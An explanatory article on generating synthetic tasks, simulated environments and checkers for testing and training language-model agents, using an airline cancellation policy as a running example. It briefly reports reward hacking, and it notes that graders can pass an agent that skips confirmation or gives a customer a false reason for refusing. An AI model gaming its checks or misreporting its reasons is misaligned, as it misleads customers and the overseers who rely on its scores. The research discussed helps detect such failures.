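# Synthetic tasks and experience for testing and training language-model agents

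## What synthetic experience is and what it is used for

A language-model agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by looking up a record, reading the result, and then changing the record or sending a message. Developers need situations in which to test and train such agents. Experience synthesis means generating those situations, including the tasks, environments and interactions, instead of collecting them from real use. *ReGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a different practice, in which a model condenses the records of an agent's past attempts into written guidance for a new attempt, with no change to the model's parameters.

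### An airline agent and its cancellation rule

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations to test customer-service agents. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a booking, and the agent must either refund the ticket or refuse, according to a written policy.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) sets out the airline's cancellation rule as a list of checks. The agent may cancel if any of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business class, or the customer bought travel insurance for an economy or basic economy ticket. Even then, the agent must refuse if any flight in the reservation has already departed. The cancellation tool does not enforce the rule, so a careless agent can refund a ticket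 when it should have refused.

Suppose a customer booked a basic economy seat three days ago and bought no insurance, and their plans have changed. The agent asks for the customer's ID, the reservation number and the reason. It then calls a tool that returns the time of booking, the cabin, the insurance status and the flight dates. None of the four grounds applies, so the agent refuses.

This conversation illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The environment is the system that the agent acts on and changes. Here it consists of the reservation database, the tools that read and write it, and the customer. A rollout is one run of the agent on one task, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in that run. The checker is the program or model that decides whether the rollout succeeded. The harness is the software around the model that manages its context (the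 text the model receives at each step), its tools, its execution and when it stops.

Terms vary between sources. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a rollout a "trial" and a checker a "grader", and uses "transcript" as another word for a trajectory. The guide also cautions that an agent's score always measures the model and the harness together.

τ-bench grades an agent mainly on the final state of the database rather than on what the agent writes. Anthropic illustrates why this matters with an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Yao and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. They concede that an agent can earn a reward of 1 while breaking the policy, for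 example by making the correct change without asking the customer to confirm it. The test is weaker still when the agent should refuse a request, because the correct database is then the unchanged one. An agent that gave the customer a false reason for refusing would pass unless the task also required particular words in its messages.

The result of one rollout also doesn't reliably predict the result of the next, because the language model and the simulated customer both sample their words at random. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all of *k* independent rollouts of a task succeed. If *c* of *n* rollouts succeed, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of possible groups of *k* rollouts that contain only successes. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the tasks in τ-bench's retail domain in a single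 attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25 percent.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives this arrangement a standard mathematical form by defining an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, a reward function, and an observation function that determines how much of the state the agent sees. The airline example is partially observable because the agent sees only what its tools return and what the customer chooses to mention, not the whole database. It must pick each action from the history of the conversation so far.

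### Learning from several attempts at one task

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more probable. With a language-model agent, the trainer typically runs several rollouts of the same task, and the checker gives each one a reward. The trainer also needs a baseline to compare rewards against, because a success provides a lot of information if the agent nearly always fails the task but none if it always passes.

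Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and takes the average reward of the group of rollouts as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out the saving in memory and also the price: GRPO often needs far more samples per task, because everything it learns comes from comparing a rollout with its peers. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the advantage of rollout *i* is

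A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

Suppose an agent attempts the basic economy case in eight rollouts. In two, it correctly refuses the refund and receives a reward of 1. In the other six, it gives in, refunds the ticket and receives 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the two correct rollouts more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. Every step in a rollout shares the same advantage, so a sensible question early in a failed conversation becomes less probable along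 with the wrongful refund at the end.

If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A task is therefore useful for this kind of training only while the agent sometimes passes it and sometimes fails, so the set of useful tasks changes as the agent improves.

### Why collected data fall short

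The most obvious shortage is of tasks. τ-bench has only 50 for its airline, which were written and checked by hand. Checking meant running an agent on each draft, reading the trajectory and revising the customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. The cancellation rule alone depends on whether the booking was made within the last 24 hours, whether the airline cancelled the flight, whether the customer has insurance, whether any flight has departed, and which of three cabins was booked. That makes 48 combinations. Some would be odd in practice, but the same 50 tasks must also cover bookings, changes and baggage.

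Whether 50 tasks are too few depends on their purpose. Anthropic advises teams to start testing an agent early in its development with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, when each change to the system tends to have a large effect. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an online overview of the field, says that a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks can measure a model, but that reinforcement learning uses far more.

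Company records contain mostly ordinary requests, even when they cover millions of real conversations, as an airline's do. An agent's worst errors may occur in rare cases, such as when an insured traveller has flown the first leg and wants a refund on the second. Records also show only what happened after the action somebody took. If a human clerk refused a refund, the log doesn't show how the customer would have responded to an offer to rebook. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* makes this second limitation its main objection to static datasets for agents that must act, see an error and recover.

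Letting the agent learn on live customers would supply the missing consequences, but Li and colleagues list expense, safety risks and privacy among the obstacles, along with the fact that real situations do not repeat. That last obstacle rules out the procedure described above, because GRPO needs a group of attempts from the same starting point and a real customer cancels a ticket only once. A simulated airline can restore its database after every rollout, so each attempt can start from the same state.

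The customers and systems in a simulation are not guaranteed to behave like real ones. An agent may therefore behave differently in simulation than in real use, which researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Real data still have a clear advantage in this respect.

### What developers synthesise, and for which purpose

A developer can generate any combination of the task, the environment, the user and the trajectory, and take the rest from people or existing software. τ-bench, for example, has a database structure, policies and tasks designed by hand, database entries generated by code from GPT-4, and a customer played by another version of GPT-4.

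Synthesising a task means generating a starting state, a request and a test of success. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a program to build tasks set at a telephone company's support desk from smaller blocks. Each block contains a function that creates a fault (such as switching on a phone's airplane mode), a tool call that repairs it, and an assertion that holds only after the repair. They combined blocks from 15 groups to make 2,285 tasks and kept a balanced selection of 114 for the test. Their airline domain, taken from τ-bench, still had 50 tasks.

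A synthetic environment can be ordinary code with a database behind it, or a language model that predicts what the database and tools would return, as in the DreamGym system. A synthetic user, or user simulator, is a language model that plays the person the agent is serving, usually from instructions that the agent cannot see. User simulators make mistakes, which can cause the agent to fail a task. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customers in τ-bench's retail domain had an error rate of 40 percent, with 12 percent critical errors. In their telephone domain, where the simulated customer can act only through the controls of a mock phone, the rates were 16 and 6 percent.

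Developers train models to imitate synthetic trajectories. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes the usual method, in which a strong model attempts each task several times and the developer keeps the successful attempts as training data for a smaller model. The strong model's ability limits this method, because a task it never solves yields no examples to imitate.

Synthetic tasks and experience are used for either testing or training, and the same simulated airline can be used for both. A test needs tasks whose verdicts people can trust, and it can keep tasks that the agent always passes to detect later decline. Training needs many tasks of the right difficulty, and a faulty checker does more harm there. A wrong pass in a test distorts one score, but in training it makes the agent more likely to repeat the behavior that earned the pass. The agent may end up collecting reward without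 doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Training and testing can also differ in their technical requirements. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts a kind of learned simulator that researchers had used for training agents so that it can test them. This requires starting an episode from a chosen configuration of the environment, modeling the actions of the agent under test, and predicting whether the episode ends in failure. Some companies sell to both markets. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, describes a start-up that builds simulated firms, with codebases, support tickets, email and chat threads, for training and testing agents.

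### Origins

The idea of learning in an artificial world is much older than language-model agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces one line of this work to a 1990 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller learns with the help of a model of its environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, revived the design with modern neural networks. They trained a controller entirely inside a learned imitation of a video game, and it then worked in the actual game. The controller could exploit flaws in the imitation, a problem that persists in the field, and they countered this by making the imitation noisier. Another line of work concerns which worlds to build. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, argued that developers cannot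 list every edge case by hand. They instead used an algorithm, PAIRED, to set the free parameters of an environment, such as the positions of walls in a maze. Random settings rarely produced interesting mazes, and an adversary trained only to minimise the agent's reward produced unsolvable ones. PAIRED therefore has a second agent attempt the same maze and rewards the maze designer for the second agent's score minus the first agent's, which approximates regret. The designer gets no reward when both agents fail, so it learns to build mazes that are hard but solvable.

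Language models made it possible to write whole environments, whereas PAIRED could only adjust one that a developer had supplied. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) believed their *AgentGen* was the first framework to do this for training language-model agents. They gave a model random passages of text as inspiration and had it write an environment in code, then easier and harder tasks within it. A question about peanut butter powder, for example, led to an environment about a nutritionist compiling a recipe book. They produced 592 environments with 20 tasks each and used a conventional planning program to obtain 7,246 trajectories. After training on these, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model improved from 3.0 to 33.3 on unseen planning tasks in the same programming language. Its success rate on tasks in other languages rose less, by 10 points. Work of this sort multiplied in 2025 and 2026. Li and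 colleagues divide it into symbolic synthesis, where code determines what happens next, and neural synthesis, where a trained network predicts it. They describe a widening range of symbolic environments, from those built from existing datasets and code repositories, to simplified copies of real websites and software, to those that a model invents from a few examples or none. They judge that methods for checking that such environments run correctly are well established, but that methods for judging their diversity, difficulty and resemblance to the real world are still preliminary.

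## Building the environment: a model that imitates it, or code that runs

To practise cancellations, the airline agent needs a simulated booking system. Looking up a reservation must return its cabin, booking time and insurance status, and once the agent cancels a ticket, every later lookup must show the cancellation. Either a language model or a program with a database can supply these responses. A language model can respond to any action without new software, but its responses may contradict each other. A program takes more work to set up, but it bases its responses on stored records, which a checker can inspect afterwards.

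### How DreamGym imitates an environment

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built DreamGym around an experience model, a language model that predicts the next state and the reward. They argue that an agent can learn without a faithful copy of the real system, as long as the interactions are varied and informative and follow causally from the agent's actions.

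DreamGym's experience model reads and writes states as short text. For a shopping site, it lists the products and buttons on a page and leaves out the surrounding HTML. When the agent moves to the real site, a conversion rule or a small fine-tuned model converts its pages to the same form.

1. The agent chooses an action in the current state, such as clicking a button.
2. DreamGym turns the state and action into a vector and retrieves the *k* most similar cases from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The buffer starts with recordings from the real environment and grows as training produces new rollouts.
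3. The experience model receives these cases, the task instruction and the history of the rollout so far.
4. It writes a reasoning trace, which explains what the action should cause.
5. It writes the next state and the reward. The reward is 1 at the final step of a successful rollout and 0 everywhere else.

In symbols, (*s*_{t+1}, *r*_{t+1}) = M_exp(*R*_t | *h*_t, *d*_1 … *d*_k, τ), where *R*_t is the reasoning trace, *h*_t is the history including the latest action, *d*_1 to *d*_k are the retrieved cases, and τ is the task.

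In one published example, the agent must find the message that a programmer called Jack attached to his first commit (a saved change to code) of April 2023. The agent clicks on a count of commits. The experience model reasons that this was the intended action and produces a list of commits by date. The agent opens the first entry, and the model produces a page with the message "Add API migration notes". The model made up the commit, its author's full name and the message. The overview page dates the latest commit to 2 April, but the list on the next page runs to 8 April, which is inconsistent unless the overview covers only Jack's own commits.

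To train the experience model, Chen and colleagues collected between 3,600 and 5,200 trajectories for each benchmark. A stronger language model wrote an explanation for every step. For the shopping benchmark, it also saw the task and whether the attempt had succeeded. Chen and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce both the explanation *R*\* and the next state *s*′ by minimising

−log P(*R*\* | *s*, *a*, *H*, *D*) − log P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *R*\*, *H*, *D*)

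where *s* and *a* are the current state and action, *H* is the history and *D* the retrieved cases. The explanation appears among the conditions for predicting *s*′, so the model learns to base the next state on its own reasoning.

### How agents trained in DreamGym performed

Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym on three benchmarks. WebShop imitates an online shop with 1.18 million products. ALFWorld gives the agent household chores in a home that it explores through text. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and the code platform GitLab.

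The DreamGym experiments used three small models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Some agents learned by reinforcement learning in the benchmark itself, from 80,000 transitions (single steps, each with its state, action, next state and reward). Others learned only in DreamGym, and a third group learned in DreamGym and then from 5,000 real transitions. "Real" here means produced by the benchmark's own software, and none of these agents trained on live websites. The table gives success rates on the benchmarks in percent, in the order Llama 3B / Llama 8B / Qwen 7B.

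| Benchmark and algorithm | 80,000 real transitions | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GRPO | 62.1 / 65.0 / 66.1 | 59.3 / 63.9 / 68.3 | 70.5 / 75.0 / 72.1 |
| WebShop, PPO | 59.9 / 64.2 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 58.1 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 63.9 / 73.7 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 65.3 / 70.9 / 79.8 | 62.1 / 66.3 / 71.0 | 65.0 / 75.9 / 82.4 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 47.0 / 72.9 / 81.1 | 40.5 / 70.8 / 72.7 | 49.1 / 73.3 / 79.9 |
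| WebArena-Lite, GRPO | 7.3 / 6.1 / 6.1 | 13.3 / 9.1 / 12.7 | 13.9 / 9.7 / 11.2 |
| WebArena-Lite, PPO | 6.7 / 4.8 / 7.3 | 14.5 / 10.9 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 10.9 / 13.9 |

Agents trained only in DreamGym scored on average 1.7 points lower on WebShop and 5.6 points lower on ALFWorld than agents trained in the benchmarks themselves. Chen and colleagues describe the two kinds of training as on par, which is fair for WebShop but generous for ALFWorld, where Qwen scored more than 8 points lower under both algorithms. DreamGym agents that also trained on 5,000 real transitions beat agents trained on 80,000 real transitions in nine of the twelve comparisons on these two benchmarks, and fell short by at most 1.2 points in the other three.

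The agents trained only in DreamGym used no real transitions in their own reinforcement learning, but the experience model was trained on real data. At about ten steps per trajectory, that data came to roughly 36,000 to 52,000 transitions per benchmark. Old recordings are sufficient, even those of other people's agents, so the data is easier to obtain than fresh interactions. Fewer transitions may be enough, since an experience model based on Llama 8B and trained on 10,000 recorded steps produced WebShop agents with a success rate above 50 percent.

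The WebArena-Lite results contain an error. Both the preprint, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), and the 2026 conference version state that agents trained purely in DreamGym succeed more than 30 percent of the time with all three models, but the table in each shows 9.1 to 14.5 percent. The abstract's claim that DreamGym outperforms every baseline by over 30 percent is true only of relative gains, the smallest of which is from 7.3 to 10.0 percent. In absolute terms, one model solved 22 of the 165 tasks (13.3 percent) after training in DreamGym and 12 after training in the benchmark.

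The scores are imprecise because the benchmark has only 165 tasks. A score of 13.3 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the smallest gap under GRPO, 15 tasks against 10, could easily be chance. But all six comparisons favour DreamGym, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. A better explanation is that training in the benchmark went badly. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at a time and had to restart the servers by hand. Their training data also included rollouts that failed to execute and tasks that the benchmark's checker misjudged. The result supports using an experience model when the real environment is slow and unreliable, but it doesn't show that training in an imitation works better than training in a reliable real environment.

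Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the reasoning trace, success fell from 63.9 to 55.8 percent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 percent on WebArena-Lite. Without the replay buffer, it fell to 59.2 and 9.7 percent. To test the value of the history, they had GPT-4o score 100 trajectories, and the scores for consistency dropped sharply when the experience model couldn't see earlier steps. A trajectory that GPT-4o judges coherent may still differ from what the real site would have done.

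### What the improvement bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves in the real environment after an update in the simulated one. Let π be the agent's policy (its probabilities for each action in each state) before the update and π′ the policy after it. Let J be the expected return in the real environment, meaning the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. Then

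J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 4γV_max δ / (1 − γ)² − 2 [ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² ]

G is the estimated gain inside the experience model, and δ limits how far the update may move the policy in any state. R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and V_max = R_max / (1 − γ) is an upper bound on the return. ε_R is the experience model's largest error in the reward for any state and action. ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. If the real environment is deterministic, that distance is the probability that the model predicts the wrong next state.

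A simulator with an error of only 0.01 in both rewards and transitions would be excellent. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the reward part is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 and the transition part is 2 × 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.0025 = 7.6. Their sum, doubled, is 15.6. DreamGym gives a reward of 1 once, at the end of a successful rollout, so an agent's return stays between 0 and 1 and can improve by at most 1. The guarantee is therefore only that the return falls by no more than about 15, which is true of any agent because the return can't fall by more than 1.

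Part of the problem is that the formula allows a reward at every step, and so a return of up to 20. If the same proof uses the true maximum return of 1, the error term falls to 2 × (0.01 + 2 × 0.95 × 0.01) / 0.05 = 1.16, which is still too large. In the published form, the penalty for moving the policy is even larger. With these values it is 30,400 × δ, which is about 30 points even when δ = 0.001.

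Each error is also a maximum over every state and action. When an experience model has to invent a page's contents, as with Jack's commit, it has almost no chance of matching the real page, so ε_P is close to 1. Chen and colleagues assert that both errors can be very small in practice, but GPT-4o's scores measure neither. The case for DreamGym therefore rests on its benchmark results. The formula still shows which errors matter most. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the effective length of a task, 1 / (1 − γ), and the effect of transition errors grows with its square.

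### Prompted simulators and their errors

A developer can also use a simulator without training it. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) introduced Simia, which prompts a reasoning model with the tool specifications, the history, a reference trajectory and the expected response format. The model writes what each tool returns, without access to the real system. One version, Simia-SFT, expands seed trajectories into new ones for an agent to imitate. Another, Simia-RL, runs the simulator while the agent trains by reinforcement learning.

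According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the same model also calculates the reward in Simia-RL, and agents trained this way did better on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks, than agents trained in the real environment. The survey's tentative explanation is that the simulated environment was more consistent than the noisy real one.

Prompted simulators are not consistent by default, though. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that a simulated tool can return different results for the same call in the same state. Suppose two of the airline agent's rollouts look up the same reservation, and the simulator reports insurance in one but not the other. If the agent then cancels in both, it receives a reward in only one, so training encourages the cancellation in one rollout and discourages it in the other. The paper addresses this with a small table for each task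 that stores calls and their responses, so that a repeated call gets the same response. This made training much more stable. However, if a table matched on the call alone, looking up the reservation again after a cancellation would return the old details.

A simulator can also make errors that are undetectable from its responses because they are all consistent with each other. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tested simulators by recording agents' actions inside them and replaying those actions in the real environment. On ALFWorld and a science benchmark, agents succeeded more often inside a prompted simulator, but far fewer of their action sequences worked on replay. The simulator would accept an action that the real environment doesn't support and continue coherently from the false result, so the agent reached its goal in a state that could not exist. A simulator built to preserve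 the environment's constraints rejected such actions. Agents succeeded less often inside it, but more of what they did worked on replay. This is evidence against prompted simulators specifically. DreamGym trains its experience model on real transitions, and its agents were scored in the actual benchmarks, so its results already include any harm from such errors.

Replay needs a real environment to compare with. *EnvSimBench* (2026) also tests the simulator itself, using correct answers that programs have verified, because having one language model approve another's simulation would be circular. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a single model to simulate seven kinds of environment, from web pages to Android phones, and used reinforcement learning to make it more accurate. DreamGym trains a simulator for each benchmark, and a general one could save that work. But according to the survey, simulators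 drift away from reality when an agent explores states that their training didn't cover. One remedy it lists is to put a database behind the environment.

### Writing the environment as code

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took that approach in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, with a system called Agent World Model. GPT-5 writes each environment once, as a program. The agent then trains in the running program, so despite the system's name, no model predicts states during training.

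The process resembles ordinary software development. GPT-5 starts from 100 popular website names and generates 1,000 scenarios in which people create and change records, and a filter discards near-duplicates and sites that people mostly read. GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each scenario, which serve as requirements for the software. For example, a task about cancelling an order requires a table of orders with a status column.

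GPT-5 then designs the database and fills it with records that make every task possible from the start. Next it specifies the tools before writing their Python code, because writing thousands of lines in one go tended to produce tools that didn't fit together. If any piece fails to run, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The average environment has 18.5 tables, 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and 100 environments cost about $57. Many of the programs still contain bugs, but only about 4 percent of rollouts during training ran into an environment error.

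Finally, GPT-5 writes a checker for each task, which compares the database before and after the rollout and lists the relevant changes. A language model reads this list together with the trajectory and judges the outcome. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure. A badly formed tool call ends the rollout with a reward of −1.

Wang and colleagues give examples of why they use both the database and a judge. In one, an error in a tool call misled an agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. Those calls succeeded, so a judge that saw only the trajectory could have passed the rollout, but the database showed that the intended event was unchanged. In another, the database did not change, which a strict program would count as failure, but the trajectory showed that the agent had achieved what the user wanted.

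For the airline, such a checker could confirm that a permitted cancellation changed the status of one reservation and nothing else. In the basic economy case, it would confirm that no reservation changed, and the judge could check whether the agent gave the customer the right reason. But Agent World Model generates no tasks in which the agent should refuse. A developer who used it for the cancellation policy would have to add refusal tasks, or the agent would practise only permitted cancellations.

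### Code against simulation on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues compared their code environments with a simulator run by GPT-5, using the same tasks and tools. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the environments and tested them on three outside benchmarks: τ²-Bench; BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. They also trained agents in the code environments with weaker checkers. The table gives overall scores in percent for each model size.

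| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 / 53.8 / 61.3 | 15.8 / 26.4 / 36.7 | 6.2 / 6.7 / 8.4 |
| GPT-5 plays the environment | 55.5 / 52.5 / 67.7 | 13.7 / 31.3 / 31.4 | 6.2 / 6.2 / 10.6 |
| Code; judge sees only the trajectory | 51.9 / 55.5 / 65.4 | 15.7 / 26.4 / 31.0 | 6.7 / 10.6 / 10.6 |
| Code; program checks database and final answer | 55.7 / 60.0 / 65.0 | 14.9 / 29.6 / 29.5 | 6.2 / 5.6 / 8.4 |
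| Code; judge sees trajectory and database changes | 64.5 / 65.9 / 70.2 | 22.6 / 33.5 / 39.0 | 6.7 / 11.2 / 12.3 |

With the full checker, training in code produced better results than training in simulation in all nine comparisons, though some margins were small. The advantage also varied within the benchmarks. On the airline tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.5 percent after training in code and 34.0 after simulation, but on the telephone tasks it scored higher after simulation, 29.2 percent to 23.5. The smallest model's airline score fell from 21.0 percent to 19.0 after training in code and to 15.5 after simulation.

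The advantage of training in code seems to come at least as much from the checker as from the consistent states to which Wang and colleagues attribute it. In their table, when the judge saw only the trajectory, agents trained in code beat those trained in simulation in four comparisons, lost in four and tied in one. Consistent responses alone therefore brought no clear benefit, and the large gains appeared only when the judge could also see what had changed in the database. This still favours code, because a simulator has no database to inspect. But it suggests that developers who build an executable environment and then grade agents only from transcripts may lose most of its benefit.

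GPT-5 was a prompted simulator, without DreamGym's training on real transitions or its retrieval of past cases, so this experiment doesn't show how a trained experience model would compare.

Running costs differ more clearly. Wang and colleagues trained for up to 96 steps, each with 1,024 rollouts of up to 20 turns. A language model playing the environment would have added up to 20,480 model calls per step, which the code environments did not need. Each rollout had its own copy of the database, which the system restored afterwards. The judge cost about $1.80 per training step.

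### Websites with a database behind them

An agent that works through function calls needs only tools and a database, but one that looks at screens and clicks also needs pages. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, built six artificial websites for training such agents, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. They recorded people using a site of each kind and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote the visible pages, the server behind them, a database and a script to fill it with data about a fictional person. The first version usually had missing cases and buttons that did nothing. People reviewed it and the coding agent revised it, typically three to five times, until it behaved like the site in the recordings. This takes far more human labor than Agent World Model, which needs only a list of names.

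To score a task that changes something, such as sending an email, Awadallah and colleagues save the database before and after the rollout. A standard program, sqldiff, lists every row that differs, and a language model checks that the list contains all the intended changes and no others. An agent that sends the right email but also deletes a calendar entry therefore fails. When a task only asks for information, the database doesn't change, so they compare the agent's answer with one they computed when they generated the task.

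On live websites, by contrast, they had to use a language model to score screenshots and actions against a list of criteria, and they found these scores noisier. They therefore prefer an artificial site whenever a task can run on one. But live websites supplied 60 percent of the final training data and the artificial sites 12.8 percent, because six sites cannot match the web's variety.

The 9-billion-parameter model solved 63.4 percent of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live sites, compared with 34.1 percent for its 7-billion-parameter predecessor. Awadallah and colleagues also changed the checkers, the data mix and the agent that produced the demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the artificial sites.

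### Choosing between them, and adding real interaction

Code is the better choice when a database can hold everything that decides success and the developer can state the rules for changing it. Bookings, orders, calendars and account settings all qualify, and so does the airline. Several systems now automate much of the work of building these environments. *ScaleEnv*, for example, designs tools and databases, checks that they work and assembles solvable tasks from them. If a developer has recordings of a tool's inputs and outputs but not its source code, a language model can write a program that reproduces the recorded behavior. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this for personal applications, using both successful and failed calls. The resulting programs save their state between turns.

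An experience model makes sense when the responses are too open-ended to program, as with search results or unfamiliar web pages, or when the developer has recordings of a system but cannot reset it or run many copies. WebArena was such a case for Chen and colleagues. Many environments have some parts that suit a program and others that suit a model, and the developer can use both. In the airline environment, a program should store the reservations, including whether the customer has insurance, and determine what the tools return, while a language model plays the customer.

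Neither approach removes the need for real interaction. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) points out that simulated tools return clean results, while real ones time out, fail halfway or reject requests that come too fast. A program can inject such faults, and more of them as training goes on, but only the kinds its developer has thought of. DreamGym's results suggest doing most of the training in the synthetic environment and finishing with a smaller amount in the real one. On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents trained on 5,000 real transitions after synthetic training generally outperformed those trained on 80,000 real transitions alone. On WebArena-Lite, the real transitions added little, so finishing in the real environment helps only if it works well enough for the agent to learn from it.

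The airline's developer could set aside a test copy of the actual booking system for this last stage. Before then, the developer can replay a sample of rollouts that succeeded in the synthetic airline, running the same actions on matching reservations in the copy, and count how many still succeed. If many fail, the synthetic airline needs repair before the agent trains in it further. Once the agent reaches live systems, the developer can let it look things up there but keep refunds and other irreversible actions in the synthetic airline, much as Awadallah and colleagues did with purchases and messages.

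## Deciding which situations the tasks must cover

A developer who can generate any number of tasks for the airline agent still has to decide which ones to generate. Coverage is the share of a given set of situations that the tasks include, so the developer must specify the set before a coverage figure has any meaning. For example, the same tasks can cover every tool the agent has but only a small part of the circumstances in which it must use them.

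### Counting the cases in the cancellation rule

Suppose, for simplicity, that the airline has not cancelled the flight and the customer has not flown any part of the trip. Whether the agent may cancel then depends on three yes-or-no questions: did the customer book within the last 24 hours, is the cabin business class, and does travel insurance cover the reason for cancelling? There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. The agent may cancel in the seven cases where at least one answer is yes, and must refuse in the eighth.

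Two tasks can cover both outcomes. In one, the agent should refund a customer with an old, uninsured business-class booking. In the other, it should refuse a refund to a customer with an old, uninsured economy booking. These tasks cover only a quarter of the cases, and an agent that checked the cabin but ignored the booking date and insurance would pass both.

The customer might first ask for another change to the booking, which the agent either can make or must refuse. This doubles the eight cases to sixteen. If the change is an upgrade to business class, eight of these are impossible because the customer is already in business class. In seven of the remaining eight, the upgrade request doesn't affect whether the agent may cancel. In the last one, an old, uninsured economy booking becomes a business booking, so the agent may now cancel it. A developer who tests upgrades and cancellations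 separately will never test this combination.

The full rule, with its 48 combinations, is larger still, and the number doubles to 96 if the reason for cancelling also counts.

### Sets that a developer could choose

The loosest kind of set is a list of topics. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model for professional work, describes this approach. After each round of task generation, the developers review the whole collection by professional context, expected output, required capabilities and tools. Such a review can reveal that no task involves refunds, but if some do, it can't reveal that they all depend on the same condition.

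Tools are easier to count. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting agents after each change, defines tool coverage as the number of tools that the agent called during the tests divided by the number available. A single trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones. The framework also measures coverage of decision paths, meaning the order in which an agent acts and calls tools. Nobody can list every possible path, so it estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find:

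total ≈ *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of distinct paths observed, *f*₁ the number observed exactly once and *f*₂ the number observed exactly twice. If the tests produce 30 paths, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice, the estimated total is 30 + 144 / 12 = 42, and coverage is 30 / 42, or about 71 percent. The estimate depends on which paths this agent happened to take. If it never tries an upgrade before a cancellation, that path is missing from both the observed count and the estimated total, and the estimate overstates coverage.

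A developer can take the set of situations from the software itself instead of estimating it. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a system of several agents as a graph. Its tests must exercise every reachable agent, every tool that an agent is allowed or forbidden to use, and every route by which one agent delegates to another. The paper's benchmarks yield 403 such items, so the percentage covered has an exact denominator. But such a graph marks the cancellation tool only as allowed or restricted for an agent, so it omits the conditions under which the airline allows the tool to be used.

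Program code is another exact set. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used open-source agents, focusing on the part of the harness that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to execute it. On average the tests ran 44 percent of the lines in this code, with a range from 5 to 93 percent. When the researchers planted faults in it, the tests caught only 34 percent of them. A test can run a line without checking that it works correctly, and a task can likewise put an agent in a situation without checking that it responds correctly.

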